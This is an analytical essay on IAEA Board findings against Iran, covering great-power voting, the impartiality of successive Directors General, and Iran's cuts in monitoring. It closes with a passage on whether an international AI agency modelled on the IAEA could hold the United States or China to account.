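Commercial interests do not explain their earlier support. When they abstained in September 2005, Russia had an $800 million contract to build Iran's first nuclear power reactor and China was buying Iranian oil, as DW reported. Both still had these interests when they voted yes in February 2006. Russia said it abstained because the September text contained "some ambiguous assessments" (Iran Watch). The February text was milder and gave Iran another month, and Russia said it was "satisfied" with the vote, according to Dawn's *West, Russia hail IAEA resolution* (2006).

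Voting yes also left the two governments in control of what followed, because the Security Council could impose nothing on Iran without their consent. They could support reporting Iran to the Council and then weaken the sanctions there. They could also tell Washington that the UN was dealing with the problem, which left less excuse for a war.

Russia and China changed course between 2012 and 2020, and Iran's safeguards record had not improved enough to explain it. Inspectors had found uranium particles at Turquzabad in 2019, and Iran was refusing access to two other sites. Russia argued in 2020 that the questions concerned old activities and had no bearing on present danger. That is a fair argument about urgency, but the Board had also acted on old breaches in 2005, including some that Iran had already corrected. Russia abstained in that vote and supported a further resolution soon afterwards.

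The most likely cause is the American withdrawal from the JCPOA in 2018. Russia and China had negotiated that agreement with the United States, which restored its sanctions after withdrawing, including penalties on foreign companies that traded with Iran. By June 2020, Russia and China saw little reason to help the United States press Iran over safeguards. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which it used Iranian drones, brought Russia and Iran closer but came too late to have caused the change.

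Russia and China kept voting no as the evidence grew stronger after June 2020, when inspectors found uranium at Varamin and Marivan. They have also opposed the consequences in the UN Security Council, where on 17 September 2026, eight days after the Board reported Iran, they vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the draft and two abstained (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Snapback, which their vetoes could not block, had given them a further reason to resist.

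Russia and China do not always oppose Western resolutions. They opposed the finding on Syria in June 2011 but supported a resolution on Iran that November. China opposed the 1993 finding on North Korea, while Russia supported it. Both governments seem to decide each vote by how it would affect their relations with the accused state and with Washington.

### Evidence of pressure and inducements

Some bargains are visible in the text of the resolutions. The Board had to postpone its February 2006 vote by a day because Egypt wanted a clause implying that Israel should give up its nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a reference to a Middle East free of "weapons of mass destruction", which took the exclusive focus off Israel, and Egypt voted yes (DW). The concession won Egypt's vote but did not change what the Board said about Iran, so it did not distort the evidence.

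The sponsors lobby openly. In November 2024 they told the Board that their delegations had "engaged broadly" with other members to explain the draft and hear their views, and urged it not to be "intimidated by threats from Iran" (The Iran Primer). Iran presses the Board as a whole, and before the June 2025 vote it threatened to "react very strongly" by reducing its cooperation with the inspectors. A government that abstained because it feared the inspectors would lose access to Iran's sites was also responding to pressure, although nobody had directly threatened it or offered it anything.

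India's case is unusual because American officials and politicians said publicly what depended on its vote. Private promises of aid, trade or arms would leave less evidence, but statistics might detect them where testimony cannot. In 2006, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent while the country held a temporary seat on the Security Council, and by more in years when the Council mattered most. They took this as evidence that the United States was buying votes.

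Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of how members of the IAEA's Board vote or of the aid they receive. Such a study is feasible in principle, because 22 of the seats rotate and a researcher could compare a country's aid before, during and after its term. Linking the aid to particular votes would be much harder, because the Board has held few contested votes and several of those have no public record of how each member voted. The governments most likely to receive aid also often abstain, which helps a resolution's sponsors almost as much as a yes vote.

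## How far the Directors General have been independent

Board members vote on reports signed by the Director General. Few have their own satellites or laboratories, so most depend on him for the facts. The United States said that Mohamed ElBaradei shielded Iran. Iran has said that his successors, Yukiya Amano and Rafael Grossi, served the United States and Israel.

All three Directors General made choices that another person might have made differently, but that alone does not make them biased. A Director General is biased if he would have reported the same facts differently had they concerned another country. Nobody can observe this directly, but we can check whether later discoveries confirmed his reports and whether he left out facts that hurt the side he supposedly favoured.

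### What a Director General can decide

Findlay reports that the head of the safeguards department gives the Director General a list of discrepancies every month. Most are trivial, such as broken equipment. The Director General can report a serious one to the Board in writing or, as Hans Blix did with Romania, only in person. Staff usually brief Board members informally before the Board discusses a written report, which also shows the Director General how strong a conclusion the members will accept.

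Blix had five advisers and, by one account, largely let the safeguards staff draft reports. ElBaradei doubled the number of advisers and moved the final drafting into his own office. Amano expanded the office again, but reportedly cared more about the conclusions than the exact wording.

The Director General's most sensitive choice is how to use intelligence from governments. They often supply it on condition that the IAEA keeps it secret, because disclosure could endanger an informant or reveal a technical method. The accused state then cannot rebut evidence it has not seen, and the Director General in effect vouches for that evidence to the Board.

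Documents given to the IAEA may be forged. Robert Kelley, the former IAEA inspections director who doubts that Syria had a weapons programme, describes two cases in an article that the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI republished. In 1995 the *Sunday Times* gave the IAEA documents suggesting that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The agency found mistakes in their dates, markings and language, and inspections later that year confirmed that the programme had not resumed. In 2003 the IAEA received more forgeries, about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

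### ElBaradei and the charge that he shielded Iran

In late 2004 some American officials accused ElBaradei of deliberately hiding damning details about Iran from the Board, but they offered no evidence, according to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum. John Bolton later wrote that ElBaradei had "heavily edited" a report in September 2003, after inspectors found that Iran had repainted and retiled rooms at the Kalaye Electric workshop just before they arrived. ElBaradei may have cut details, but he did not hide the matter. Findlay points out that Bolton himself wrote in his book that ElBaradei reported some of what the inspectors had found.

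The Bush administration tried to deny Mohamed ElBaradei a third term. VOA's *US Signals Opposition to Third Term at IAEA for ElBaradei* reported that the administration publicly cited a general policy against heads of UN agencies serving more than two terms. This was not very convincing, since his two predecessors had served 20 and 16 years. Pomper's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration had intercepted dozens of ElBaradei's calls with Iranian diplomats and was searching them for material to use against him.

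By tradition, a candidate who receives less than two-thirds of the Board's votes stands aside, so the United States needed only 11 other members to block ElBaradei, according to Arms Control Today's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*, but it could not find them. "Everyone turned us down, even the Brits," an American policymaker said in a press report quoted in The Washington Note's *Bolton's Wrath*. Washington dropped its opposition in June 2005, and the Board recommended ElBaradei by consensus days later. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's budget, but it could not remove a Director General whom other governments trusted.

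Much of that trust came from ElBaradei's reporting on Iraq. Before the American invasion in March 2003, he reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and American inspectors later confirmed this. Kelley, who worked on the IAEA's Iraq team, thinks ElBaradei was too gentle with Washington even then. ElBaradei called the documents linking Iraq to African uranium "not authentic", where Kelley would have preferred "blatant and amateurish forgeries". ElBaradei also said that some aluminium tubes were for rockets, not centrifuges, but did not publish the engineering details. American officials accused him of softening reports to help Iran, but he also softened his report on the forged documents, which embarrassed the United States. His memoirs confirm that he asked colleagues for "less sensational terminology" about them.

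The stronger criticism of ElBaradei is that he delayed. Heinonen and Carlson told Findlay that inspectors had detected early signs of noncompliance in Iran that ElBaradei thought too weak to take to the Board. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, says that ElBaradei never substantially altered a report but sometimes suggested waiting until the facts were clearer. That could be true, and so could Heinonen's reply that waiting gave the guilty state time to fix the problem.

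ElBaradei was just as reluctant to confront Syria. He opposed the special inspection that Western governments wanted, saying it had "no obvious legal basis", although Syria had refused further visits and inspectors had already found undeclared uranium. Findlay finds this reasoning odd. ElBaradei instead appealed to President Assad through a Syrian businessman. But he also complained that the United States and Britain seemed willing to let the case rest, so he was hardly protecting Syria, a friend of Iran, from American pressure.

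ElBaradei's choices suggest that he preferred to avoid confrontation, probably partly because of the war in Iraq. He also used mild language about South Korea, an American ally, and Egypt, his own country, so favouritism towards Iran is unlikely. But his preference tended to help whichever state the IAEA was investigating, and it went beyond a purely technical role. He told an interviewer that Iran had "cheated" and that whether to report it to the Security Council was "clearly a political assessment" for governments. He influenced that assessment too by deciding when to raise a case.

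### Amano and the American cables

American diplomats saw ElBaradei's departure as an opportunity. In July 2009 the US mission in Vienna sent Washington a cable, reproduced as *New nuclear chief a 'once-a-decade' chance to shake up UN bureacracy* (2009), about the change of leadership and American influence at the agency. According to Consortium News, another cable that month recorded Amano's thanks for American support in his election.

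In the most damaging cable, from October 2009, the American ambassador, Glyn Davies, reported a conversation with Amano shortly before Amano took office. Amano said he would have to give some ground to developing countries, which rightly expected him to be impartial. On the most important strategic questions, however, including senior appointments and Iran's alleged weapons programme, he described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court".

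WikiLeaks released the cable in late 2010. Fox News' *UN nuke chief attacks Iran's lack of cooperation* reported that Amano declined to discuss it but said his work on Iran was factual and objective. Seed Daily quoted him as saying, "Everything in my reports are facts."

The phrase is Davies's paraphrase of Amano, written for superiors who would have welcomed it. Amano also had a reason to please the U.S. government, which had helped elect him. John Large, a nuclear consultant quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'*, suggested that Amano might have told other powers the same thing. The cable also records Amano telling White House officials that the IAEA should keep strictly to verification and not offer political proposals. In this he was more restrained than ElBaradei, who had sometimes acted as a mediator.

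Even so, an official about to judge an open case should not tell one interested government that he is on its side. Amano also said he had asked Heinonen whether the IAEA needed to change how it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria. That could have been an innocent question from a new manager, but together with a promise of support on Iran, it gave Iran good reason to distrust his reports.

Amano's later conduct only partly fits the cable. His 2011 conclusion about Syria's bombed building matched what Washington had been saying for three years, but discoveries in 2026 confirmed it, so it need not have come from loyalty to the United States. Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian safeguards official, had argued inside the agency that the building could not have been a reactor. IAEA sources told Findlay that the safeguards department gave Abushady a full hearing before overruling him. Amano also never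 requested the special inspection in Syria that Washington wanted.

In 2010 Iran, Syria and their supporters also attacked Amano for what *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy* (Hibbs 2010) calls his "hands-off approach to Israel". Since Israel never joined the NPT, Amano had little legal basis for reporting on it as he did on Iran.

### Kelley's criticism of the weapons allegations

In November 2011 Amano published the annex on Iran's suspected weapons work, and Kelley became one of its best-informed critics. He accepted that Iran once had a weapons programme and suspected that it might still have one, but he objected that the report offered very little evidence of recent work. By his count, all but three of the items were undated or from before 2004.

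Two of the three concerned computer modelling and experiments with explosives, and the report attributed them only to "two Member States". The third concerned the suspected neutron source. In 2009 the IAEA had received a two-page document describing the same alleged work, and ElBaradei had rejected it. Nobody could show where the document had been, it had no date or official markings, and it seemed to come from an Arabic word processor rather than a Persian one. Kelley did not know whether Amano had relied on the same document, but he thought Amano should have mentioned the earlier doubts. His criticism was fair, and the IAEA's more cautious treatment of the neutron source in 2015 gave it some support.

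Kelley also rejected the claim that Iran had built a chamber for explosive tests at Parchin. Kelley (2015) notes in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?* that certain member states had supplied this information. According to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011), news reports named the foreign explosives expert in the IAEA's account as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who denied helping to build the chamber.

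Danilenko had described designing a chamber for making tiny diamonds. It would have been as large as a double-decker bus and partly encased in about 700 tonnes of reinforced concrete. In *IAEA: Most PMD Claims Groundless* (2015), Kelley asked how Iran could have removed such an object without any satellite recording the trucks, when the building around it was still standing. The IAEA said it had new satellite images of a large cylinder at the site in 2000, including one from a commercial source, but did not publish them. Kelley's question is still a good one, but inspectors could not answer it partly because Iran had altered the site.

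Kelley also objected to some of the reports' technical wording. The 2011 annex said that the fast detonators Iran developed had "few" uses outside nuclear weapons, while the 2015 assessment acknowledged "growing" civilian and conventional use. Kelley replied that manufacturers had been selling them in large numbers for decades. He also thought it absurd to suppose Iran would fire detonators through long high-voltage cables down a test shaft. Engineers place the high-voltage unit centimetres from the device and send only a trigger signal over the long distance.

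Later evidence has weakened some of Kelley's other claims. He doubted the allegation of explosive tests at Marivan, partly because Iran had offered the IAEA a visit and the agency had declined. The uranium particles that inspectors found there in 2020 make Iran's innocent explanation of the site much harder to accept, although they do not prove that Iran carried out the test described in 2011. Kelley also wrote that no uranium was missing from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory and that a change in the IAEA's measurements explained the whole discrepancy. Iran's corrected records later reopened the question of whether uranium was missing.

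### Grossi and the attack on Iran

Grossi became Director General in December 2019 and inherited the questions about Iran's undeclared sites. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, he faced the most serious accusation made against any Director General. Common Dreams, an American opinion site, claims that he let the United States and Israel use the IAEA "to manufacture a pretext for war", and that he scheduled the Board's meeting to coincide with the attack.

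The claim about scheduling is weak, because the Board itself had set the deadline for the report and holds a regular meeting every June. Grossi also did not make the Board adopt the resolution, since the Director General has no vote.

Grossi's report of 31 May, two weeks before the attack, also offered little help to anyone seeking a pretext, because it said the IAEA had "no credible indications" of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear programme of the kind Iran had once had. On 17 June he told CNN that inspectors had no proof of "a systematic effort" to move towards a nuclear weapon. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, replied that this came too late and that Grossi had obscured the truth in his report. But the report had already stated that there were no credible indications of such a programme, and Iran could have quoted it before the Board voted.

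Iran has better grounds for complaining about what Grossi chose to emphasise. In April 2025 he told *Le Monde* that Iran was "not far" from having a bomb and compared its programme to a puzzle whose pieces it already possessed. This was a reasonable description of Iran's technical capacity, given its enrichment to 60 per cent. But the interview would have left people more alarmed than the one he gave CNN two months later. A Director General who often speaks to journalists may be unable to control which part of his assessment governments repeat.

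On 20 June Iran complained to the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council that Grossi had failed to mention the illegality of Israel's threats and attacks. This was an overstatement, because on the day of the first strikes he had told the Board that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked" and quoted an IAEA General Conference resolution under which such attacks violate the UN Charter and international law. But he did not condemn Israel. He has shown similar restraint over attacks on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russian forces occupy, but Russia and Ukraine blame each other for those attacks, whereas Israel openly said that it had bombed Iran. Grossi could have applied the resolution he quoted to Israel's attack without taking Iran's side on safeguards.

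Iran also says that the IAEA leaked secrets to Israel. In June 2025 Iranian media reported that documents obtained from Israel showed close contacts between Grossi and Israeli officials, and that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. Iran's intelligence service selected this material, so it is weak evidence until outsiders can examine the originals. Israel had other ways to learn the names, including from the archive it took in 2018.

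The suspicion has some basis, because IAEA officials have confided in friendly governments before. After a briefing on Syria in February 2010, Heinonen privately told American diplomats that Syria's refusal of an inspection had given the agency "a golden ticket", according to a leaked cable that Findlay cites. When reporters asked Amano later that year whether briefing one member state on an inspection before telling the Board could breach confidentiality, he said he would have to ask the lawyers. Sharing opinions with Washington is much less serious than giving Israel a list of targets, but it shows that some governments learn more than others about what the inspectors think.

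### A candidate for Secretary-General

Grossi created another problem by seeking to become UN Secretary-General while still running the IAEA. The Security Council recommends a candidate, and any of its five permanent members can veto one. Those five governments are also the most powerful members of the IAEA's Board, and they disagree about Iran. He therefore has reason to avoid offending any of them, which could make him too cautious in criticizing Iran's conduct or an American attack.

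By early December 2026 the Security Council had not agreed on a candidate. In its tenth straw poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged Grossi's candidacy and eight discouraged it, including three permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The ballot is secret, but Russia and China account for at most two of those three, so at least one of the United States, Britain and France must have opposed him. If he had hoped to win Western support through his reports on Iran, he did not win enough. The conflict of interest existed regardless of the result. The IAEA could avoid it in future by requiring a Director General to step aside before campaigning for another office.

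### What later evidence shows about bias

The reports that events have tested mostly held up, though less well on Iran's weapons work than on Iraq or Syria.

| Report | Conclusion | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ElBaradei on Iraq, 2003 | No evidence of a revived weapons programme | American inspectors agreed after the invasion |
| Amano on Syria, 2011 | The bombed building was very likely a reactor | Inspectors confirmed it in 2026 |
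| Amano on Iran, 2011 | Tests at Marivan, possible work on a neutron source | Uranium particles at Marivan, but one indicator on neutrons proved weaker |
| Amano on Iran, 2015 | Weapons work did not go beyond studies and some technical skills | Files that Israel took indicate a weapon design and plans for five warheads |
| Grossi on Iran, 2025 | A structured programme until the early 2000s, no credible sign of one since | No independent test yet |

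Amano relied on some weak evidence against Iran in 2011, and in 2015 he probably understated how far its work had gone. Both apparent errors suited the United States, which was seeking more pressure on Iran in 2011 and wanted to complete the JCPOA in 2015. They therefore do not show that he was even-handed, even though one went against Iran and the other favored it, since a Director General loyal to the United States might have made both.

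Amano's 2015 report on Iran more likely has an innocent explanation than a political one. He did not have the Iranian archive at the time, and he contradicted Iran's central denial although a milder report would have suited the negotiators better. *The IAEA Investigation into Iran's Nuclear Past* (INSS, 2015) notes that the JCPOA required only that he submit a report. He could therefore criticise Iran without stopping the deal.

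Defenders of the Directors General often point out that both sides attack them. Kelley called the 2015 assessment "more of a political document than a technical one" because he thought it protected the weak allegations of 2011. Israel called the closure of the case "political" for the opposite reason (Wilner, *UN body closes file on Iran's past nuclear weapons work*, 2015). Ed Royce, who chaired the US House foreign affairs committee, called it a "capitulation" (quoted in PJ Media, *Administration Joyful at IAEA Report Absolving Iran*, 2015).

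These attacks do not cancel out, because they had different targets. Israel and Royce objected mainly to the Board's decision to close the file, while Kelley objected to Amano's evidence. The Israeli analysts at INSS complained that the Board had let Iran "off the hook", but cited Amano's conclusions as proof of Iran's guilt. So Iran's opponents criticized Amano's assessment itself less than the uproar suggested.

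Criticism from both sides is weak evidence of neutrality. Each side judges a report by what it wanted to hear, and either can make a report look moderate or extreme by demanding more. A Director General who compromises to satisfy both is also making a political choice. When the facts favour one side, a neutral report will anger mainly the other, as ElBaradei's findings on Iraq angered Washington.

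None of this evidence shows that a Director General invented or suppressed a fact on which a noncompliance finding depended. The greatest remaining weakness is the use of state intelligence, since Kelley found no explanation in the 2015 assessment of how the IAEA had checked what governments gave it. The 2011 annex had a short section on the credibility of its information, and Findlay wants the agency to develop its standard caveats. The agency could go further and state, for each important claim, whether its inspectors had confirmed any part of it and whether specialists had tested the documents for forgery. That would show governments on the Board how much of a report they were taking on trust, while still protecting the sources.

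## Whether findings bring compliance: Iran's cuts in monitoring

Even a well-founded finding can leave inspectors knowing less if the accused state responds by restricting them, as Iran has often done. Some critics conclude that censure backfires, while its sponsors reply that giving in to such threats would invite more. Only about half of Iran's cuts were responses to the Board, though both sides tend to treat the cuts that way.

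### Ten steps since 2006

| Date | What Iran did | What had just happened | What inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily | The Board reported Iran to the Security Council | Visits beyond declared facilities, information on centrifuge manufacture |
| March 2007 | Suspended modified Code 3.1 | The Security Council added sanctions | Early notice of new plants, access to the Arak reactor site |
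| February 2021 | Stopped the JCPOA's extra monitoring, the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 | Parliament passed a law against US sanctions after an assassination | Camera recordings, daily access to enrichment plants, visits beyond declared facilities |
| June 2022 | Ordered the removal of 27 cameras and two other devices | The Board adopted a resolution | Any record of new centrifuge production |
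| September 2023 | Barred several experienced inspectors | No new resolution | Expertise, especially at enrichment plants |
| November 2024 | Ordered more advanced centrifuges into operation | The Board demanded a comprehensive report | Nothing directly |
| June 2025 | Announced a new enrichment plant | The Board found Iran in noncompliance | Nothing directly, but they have never seen the plant |
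| July 2025 | Suspended cooperation by law | Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites | Access to every site until late August |
| November 2025 | Cancelled the Cairo agreement | The Board demanded an account of Iran's uranium | An agreed procedure for returning to the bombed sites |
| 2026 | Refused access to the bombed sites, and later to everything except Bushehr | American threats and a second war | Nearly all remaining access |

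### Why a gap in the record is hard to repair

"Continuity of knowledge" is the IAEA's term for an unbroken record of what nuclear material and equipment a state has and where they are. Inspectors measure the material or count the equipment once, then rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved or altered it. If the record breaks, they have to count again and compare the result with the state's own records, the same records they were trying to check.

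The clearest example is Iran's centrifuge workshops, where cameras kept running after February 2021 but Iran held the recordings under seal, to be released if the JCPOA was revived. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) reports that an incident at the Karaj workshop in June 2021 damaged some equipment and destroyed data. When Iran ordered the cameras removed a year later, Grossi said he had three to four weeks to restore the monitoring before the loss became too great.

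That did not happen. In November 2022 the IAEA said in another report of the same name that it could eventually set a new baseline, but could not rule out that Iran's output had changed significantly while unmonitored. The IAEA (2025) concluded that continuity of knowledge about centrifuges "will not be possible to restore". Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they have no independent total to compare with that count.

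Inspectors have a good starting figure for Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the stock enriched to up to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran provided and the plants' operating records. The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not seen any of this stock for 17 months.

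If inspectors return, they can weigh the containers and measure the enrichment. They would then have to work out:

missing uranium = 440.9 kg − uranium recovered − uranium destroyed

Losses from the bombing are difficult to verify because it may have buried containers or scattered their contents, and inspectors might have to rely on Iran's estimate. The IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for a bomb corresponds to about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran could therefore keep enough for one weapon, if enriched further, by overstating its losses by less than a tenth of the stock. Samples and debris might expose a large overstatement, but perhaps not one this small.

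The gaps in monitoring also make each other worse, because a state with uncounted centrifuges could use them to enrich missing uranium at a plant inspectors have never visited. The IAEA does not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant that Iran declared in June 2025. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

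### The steps that followed a Board resolution

Five of Iran's ten steps to reduce monitoring came within two days of a Board resolution. On 6 February 2006, two days after the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, Iran told the IAEA to limit inspections to what its safeguards agreement required and to remove any extra cameras and seals by mid-February. In May 2007 the IAEA reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions* (2007) that its knowledge of parts of Iran's programme had "deteriorated", although it could still verify Iran's declared material.

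Iran had not cut monitoring after the noncompliance finding itself, in September 2005. The IAEA reported that inspectors visited the Parchin military complex on 1 November and that Iran kept applying the Additional Protocol until the February vote. Iran seems to have minded the prospect of sanctions more than the finding.

Iran's removal of cameras in June 2022 is the best evidence that resolutions can do harm. Iran had warned that it would retaliate, according to BusinessLIVE's *IAEA warns of ‘fatal blow’ to nuclear deal as Iran removes cameras* (2022), and before the Board voted it announced that it had disconnected some cameras. SpaceWar reported that about 40 others remained. But Iran had already been withholding the recordings for more than a year. That September, an Iranian nuclear official said that restoring the old system depended on the other parties to the JCPOA keeping their commitments,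 including an end to American sanctions. The resolution probably determined the timing of the removal, but the cameras' return depended on the dispute over the JCPOA.

Iran said of its new enrichment plant that it had "no choice but to respond to this political resolution", according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). But it notified the IAEA of the plant on the day of the vote and agreed to an immediate visit, so it had probably started work well before and failed to declare the plant when modified Code 3.1 required it to. The resolution may have prompted Iran to reveal a plant it had been hiding, though Israel's attack the next day stopped inspectors from seeing it.

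Cancelling the Cairo agreement reduced inspectors' access less than it seemed to, because Iran had never carried out the agreement at the bombed sites and still let inspectors into undamaged ones afterwards. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the June 2025 attacks, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material.

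### The steps with other causes

Iran suspended modified Code 3.1 in March 2007, days after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1747. An Iranian government spokesman said this "illegal resolution" had forced the decision, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. The Board was involved indirectly because it had sent the case to the Council. The IAEA objected that Iran could not change the arrangement on its own and that the safeguards agreement has no procedure for suspending it.

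The cuts of February 2021 were much larger and had little to do with the Board. The United States had left the JCPOA in 2018, and Iran began reducing its own commitments a year later. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's past weapons work, and Iran blamed Israel. Parliament passed its law within days. IAEA (2021) records that Iran said the law required it to end inspections that went beyond its safeguards agreement. According to Crisis Group, Iran's envoy promised to restore the voluntary measures if American sanctions were "effectively lifted"; he did not ask the Board to withdraw anything.

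Iran barred experienced inspectors in September 2023, ten months after the Board's last resolution, so a resolution does not explain the move. The E3 called Iran's decision politically motivated. Safeguards agreements let a state object to individual inspectors, so Iran could claim to be within its rights, but the loss of expertise was serious.

The IAEA stopped inspections in June 2025 when the bombing began. By the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors, before Iran's president signed the law suspending cooperation on 2 July. The agency stopped work again when the second war began in February 2026. That November, Iran refused even to discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained that the United States was offering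 up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

The bombing explains the loss of access much better than the Board's finding does. That loss and the 2021 cuts were the two largest reductions in monitoring in the period. But the bombing does not excuse everything Iran did afterwards. In early February 2026, before the second war, the IAEA offered to discuss how Iran could report on the damaged sites and how inspectors could reach them, and heard nothing about starting talks.

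### When pressure came before cooperation

The threat of a finding has sometimes produced cooperation. Iran made its October 2003 admissions under a Board deadline and began applying the Additional Protocol that December. The E3's offer and the invasion of Iraq probably also influenced Iran, but the Board's pressure may have worked then because Iran could still avoid a finding by cooperating.

The Board's June 2020 resolution also preceded a concession. Two months later, Iran and the IAEA issued a joint statement, and inspectors reached Marivan. Iran first responded to the November 2022 resolution by starting to enrich uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow as well, but it issued another joint statement with the IAEA in March 2023, less than four months after the resolution.

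In November 2024 the four sponsors told the Board that Iran had never kept the promises it made in five such statements since 2020, according to remarks reproduced by The Iran Primer. That was an exaggeration, since Iran did admit inspectors in 2020 and let them replace the damaged cameras at Karaj in December 2021, but it still had not explained the uranium at Turquzabad and Varamin. Three of the five statements date from September 2021, March 2022 and March 2023, all months when the Board holds a regular meeting. Iran was apparently willing to offer some access to avoid a resolution, but not to answer the questions behind it.

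### Whether censure backfires

Those who think the Board's censure is counterproductive can point to November 2024 as well as to the cameras. Iran had just discussed capping its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and the day after the vote it ordered new centrifuges into operation. The E3 said at that meeting that the stock was "well over four" times the IAEA's benchmark for a bomb. Seven months later it was more than ten times the benchmark. If Iran had kept to a cap, much less uranium would have been unaccounted for after the bombing. But nobody knows whether it would have done so, and the resolution's sponsors had good reason to doubt it.

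The record offers little evidence that restraint by the Board would have protected the inspectors' access. The Board adopted no resolution on Iran between June 2020 and June 2022, or between November 2022 and June 2024. Iran made its deepest peacetime cuts in monitoring during the first pause and barred experienced inspectors during the second.

Giving way also does harm that would not be visible in any single case. If a threat to remove cameras could stop a vote, Iran would have reason to bargain with every camera, and other states would notice. This argument is most convincing for access that a safeguards agreement already requires, because a state should not be able to demand concessions for meeting an obligation.

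The argument is less convincing for voluntary measures. Iran had not ratified the Additional Protocol, and the JCPOA cameras were part of a deal the United States had abandoned. In June 2022 the Board could reasonably have asked whether another expression of "profound concern" was worth the risk of losing the record of centrifuge production. A finding of noncompliance or a demand for a particular visit might justify that risk better than a general rebuke.

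Ten steps by one government cannot show what would have happened without the resolutions. The Board usually acts when relations are already bad, which is also when Iran is most likely to cut monitoring, so a cut can follow a resolution without being caused by it. Retaliation also becomes harder to detect once a state has little left to withdraw. Inspectors visited Bushehr on 12–15 September 2026, days after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, but by then it was the only facility they still inspected.

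Other countries add little evidence. North Korea announced it was leaving the NPT after the Board demanded a special inspection, and Syria resolved its case only after its government fell. Romania and Libya had decided to cooperate before the Board ruled. No government that contested a finding has returned to full compliance because of the finding alone, but governments that contest findings are also the least likely to comply with any other measure the Board might try.

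## Whether an international body could find a leading AI power in noncompliance

All six countries that the Board has found in noncompliance had promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons, and none could veto a Security Council resolution. This limits what people who want to copy the IAEA can learn from its record. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, among others, have suggested the IAEA as a model for governing artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead in AI, and both have vetoes. Much of an AI agency's work would be inspecting those two countries, and it would probably depend on them for most of its money.

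### What the nuclear powers agreed to

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. The treaty does not oblige them to accept safeguards, but each has signed a "voluntary offer" agreement. Under these agreements, the IAEA explains, the state offers a list of facilities and the agency may choose some of them to inspect. According to the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, the five did this to calm fears that inspections would put the nuclear industries of other countries at a commercial disadvantage.

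The IAEA inspects very little under these agreements. Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament project, lists ten facilities in the five countries that were under safeguards or held safeguarded material in 2022. The only American facility listed is a storage site, and the Chinese ones are a power reactor and an enrichment plant. The five countries can also withdraw material from safeguards on terms set out in the agreements.

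A nuclear-weapon state could still break its voluntary offer agreement, for example by falsifying the accounts of a plant the IAEA had selected. But it never promised to declare all its nuclear material, so a secret enrichment plant would not be a breach. Most of the Board's findings against other countries concerned undeclared material or sites, which would not breach a voluntary offer agreement.

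An AI treaty would have the same gap if the leading powers offered only selected data centres for inspection. Inspectors could visit those sites for years and never be able to report anything important.

### How great powers have judged one another

Other arms control treaties do bind great powers, but their record is discouraging. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines five such arrangements for lessons about AI, including New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. In January 2023 the US State Department reported that Russia was not complying, because it had refused to reschedule inspections and had stopped attending the treaty's joint commission. The commission consisted of American and Russian officials and decided by consensus, so it could not have ruled against either country. Russia suspended its participation the next month, although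 both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is closer to the IAEA, with its own inspectors and an elected council of 41 states. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) compares how the OPCW dealt with Syria and Russia. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, though Russia's support for Syria prevented tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's council and faced American sanctions, but as of November 2024 the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the allegations.

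In both cases, the accusation against Russia came from its main rival, and no international body made a finding of its own. But two cases are not many, and a war makes any investigation harder.

### Who would decide under the existing proposals

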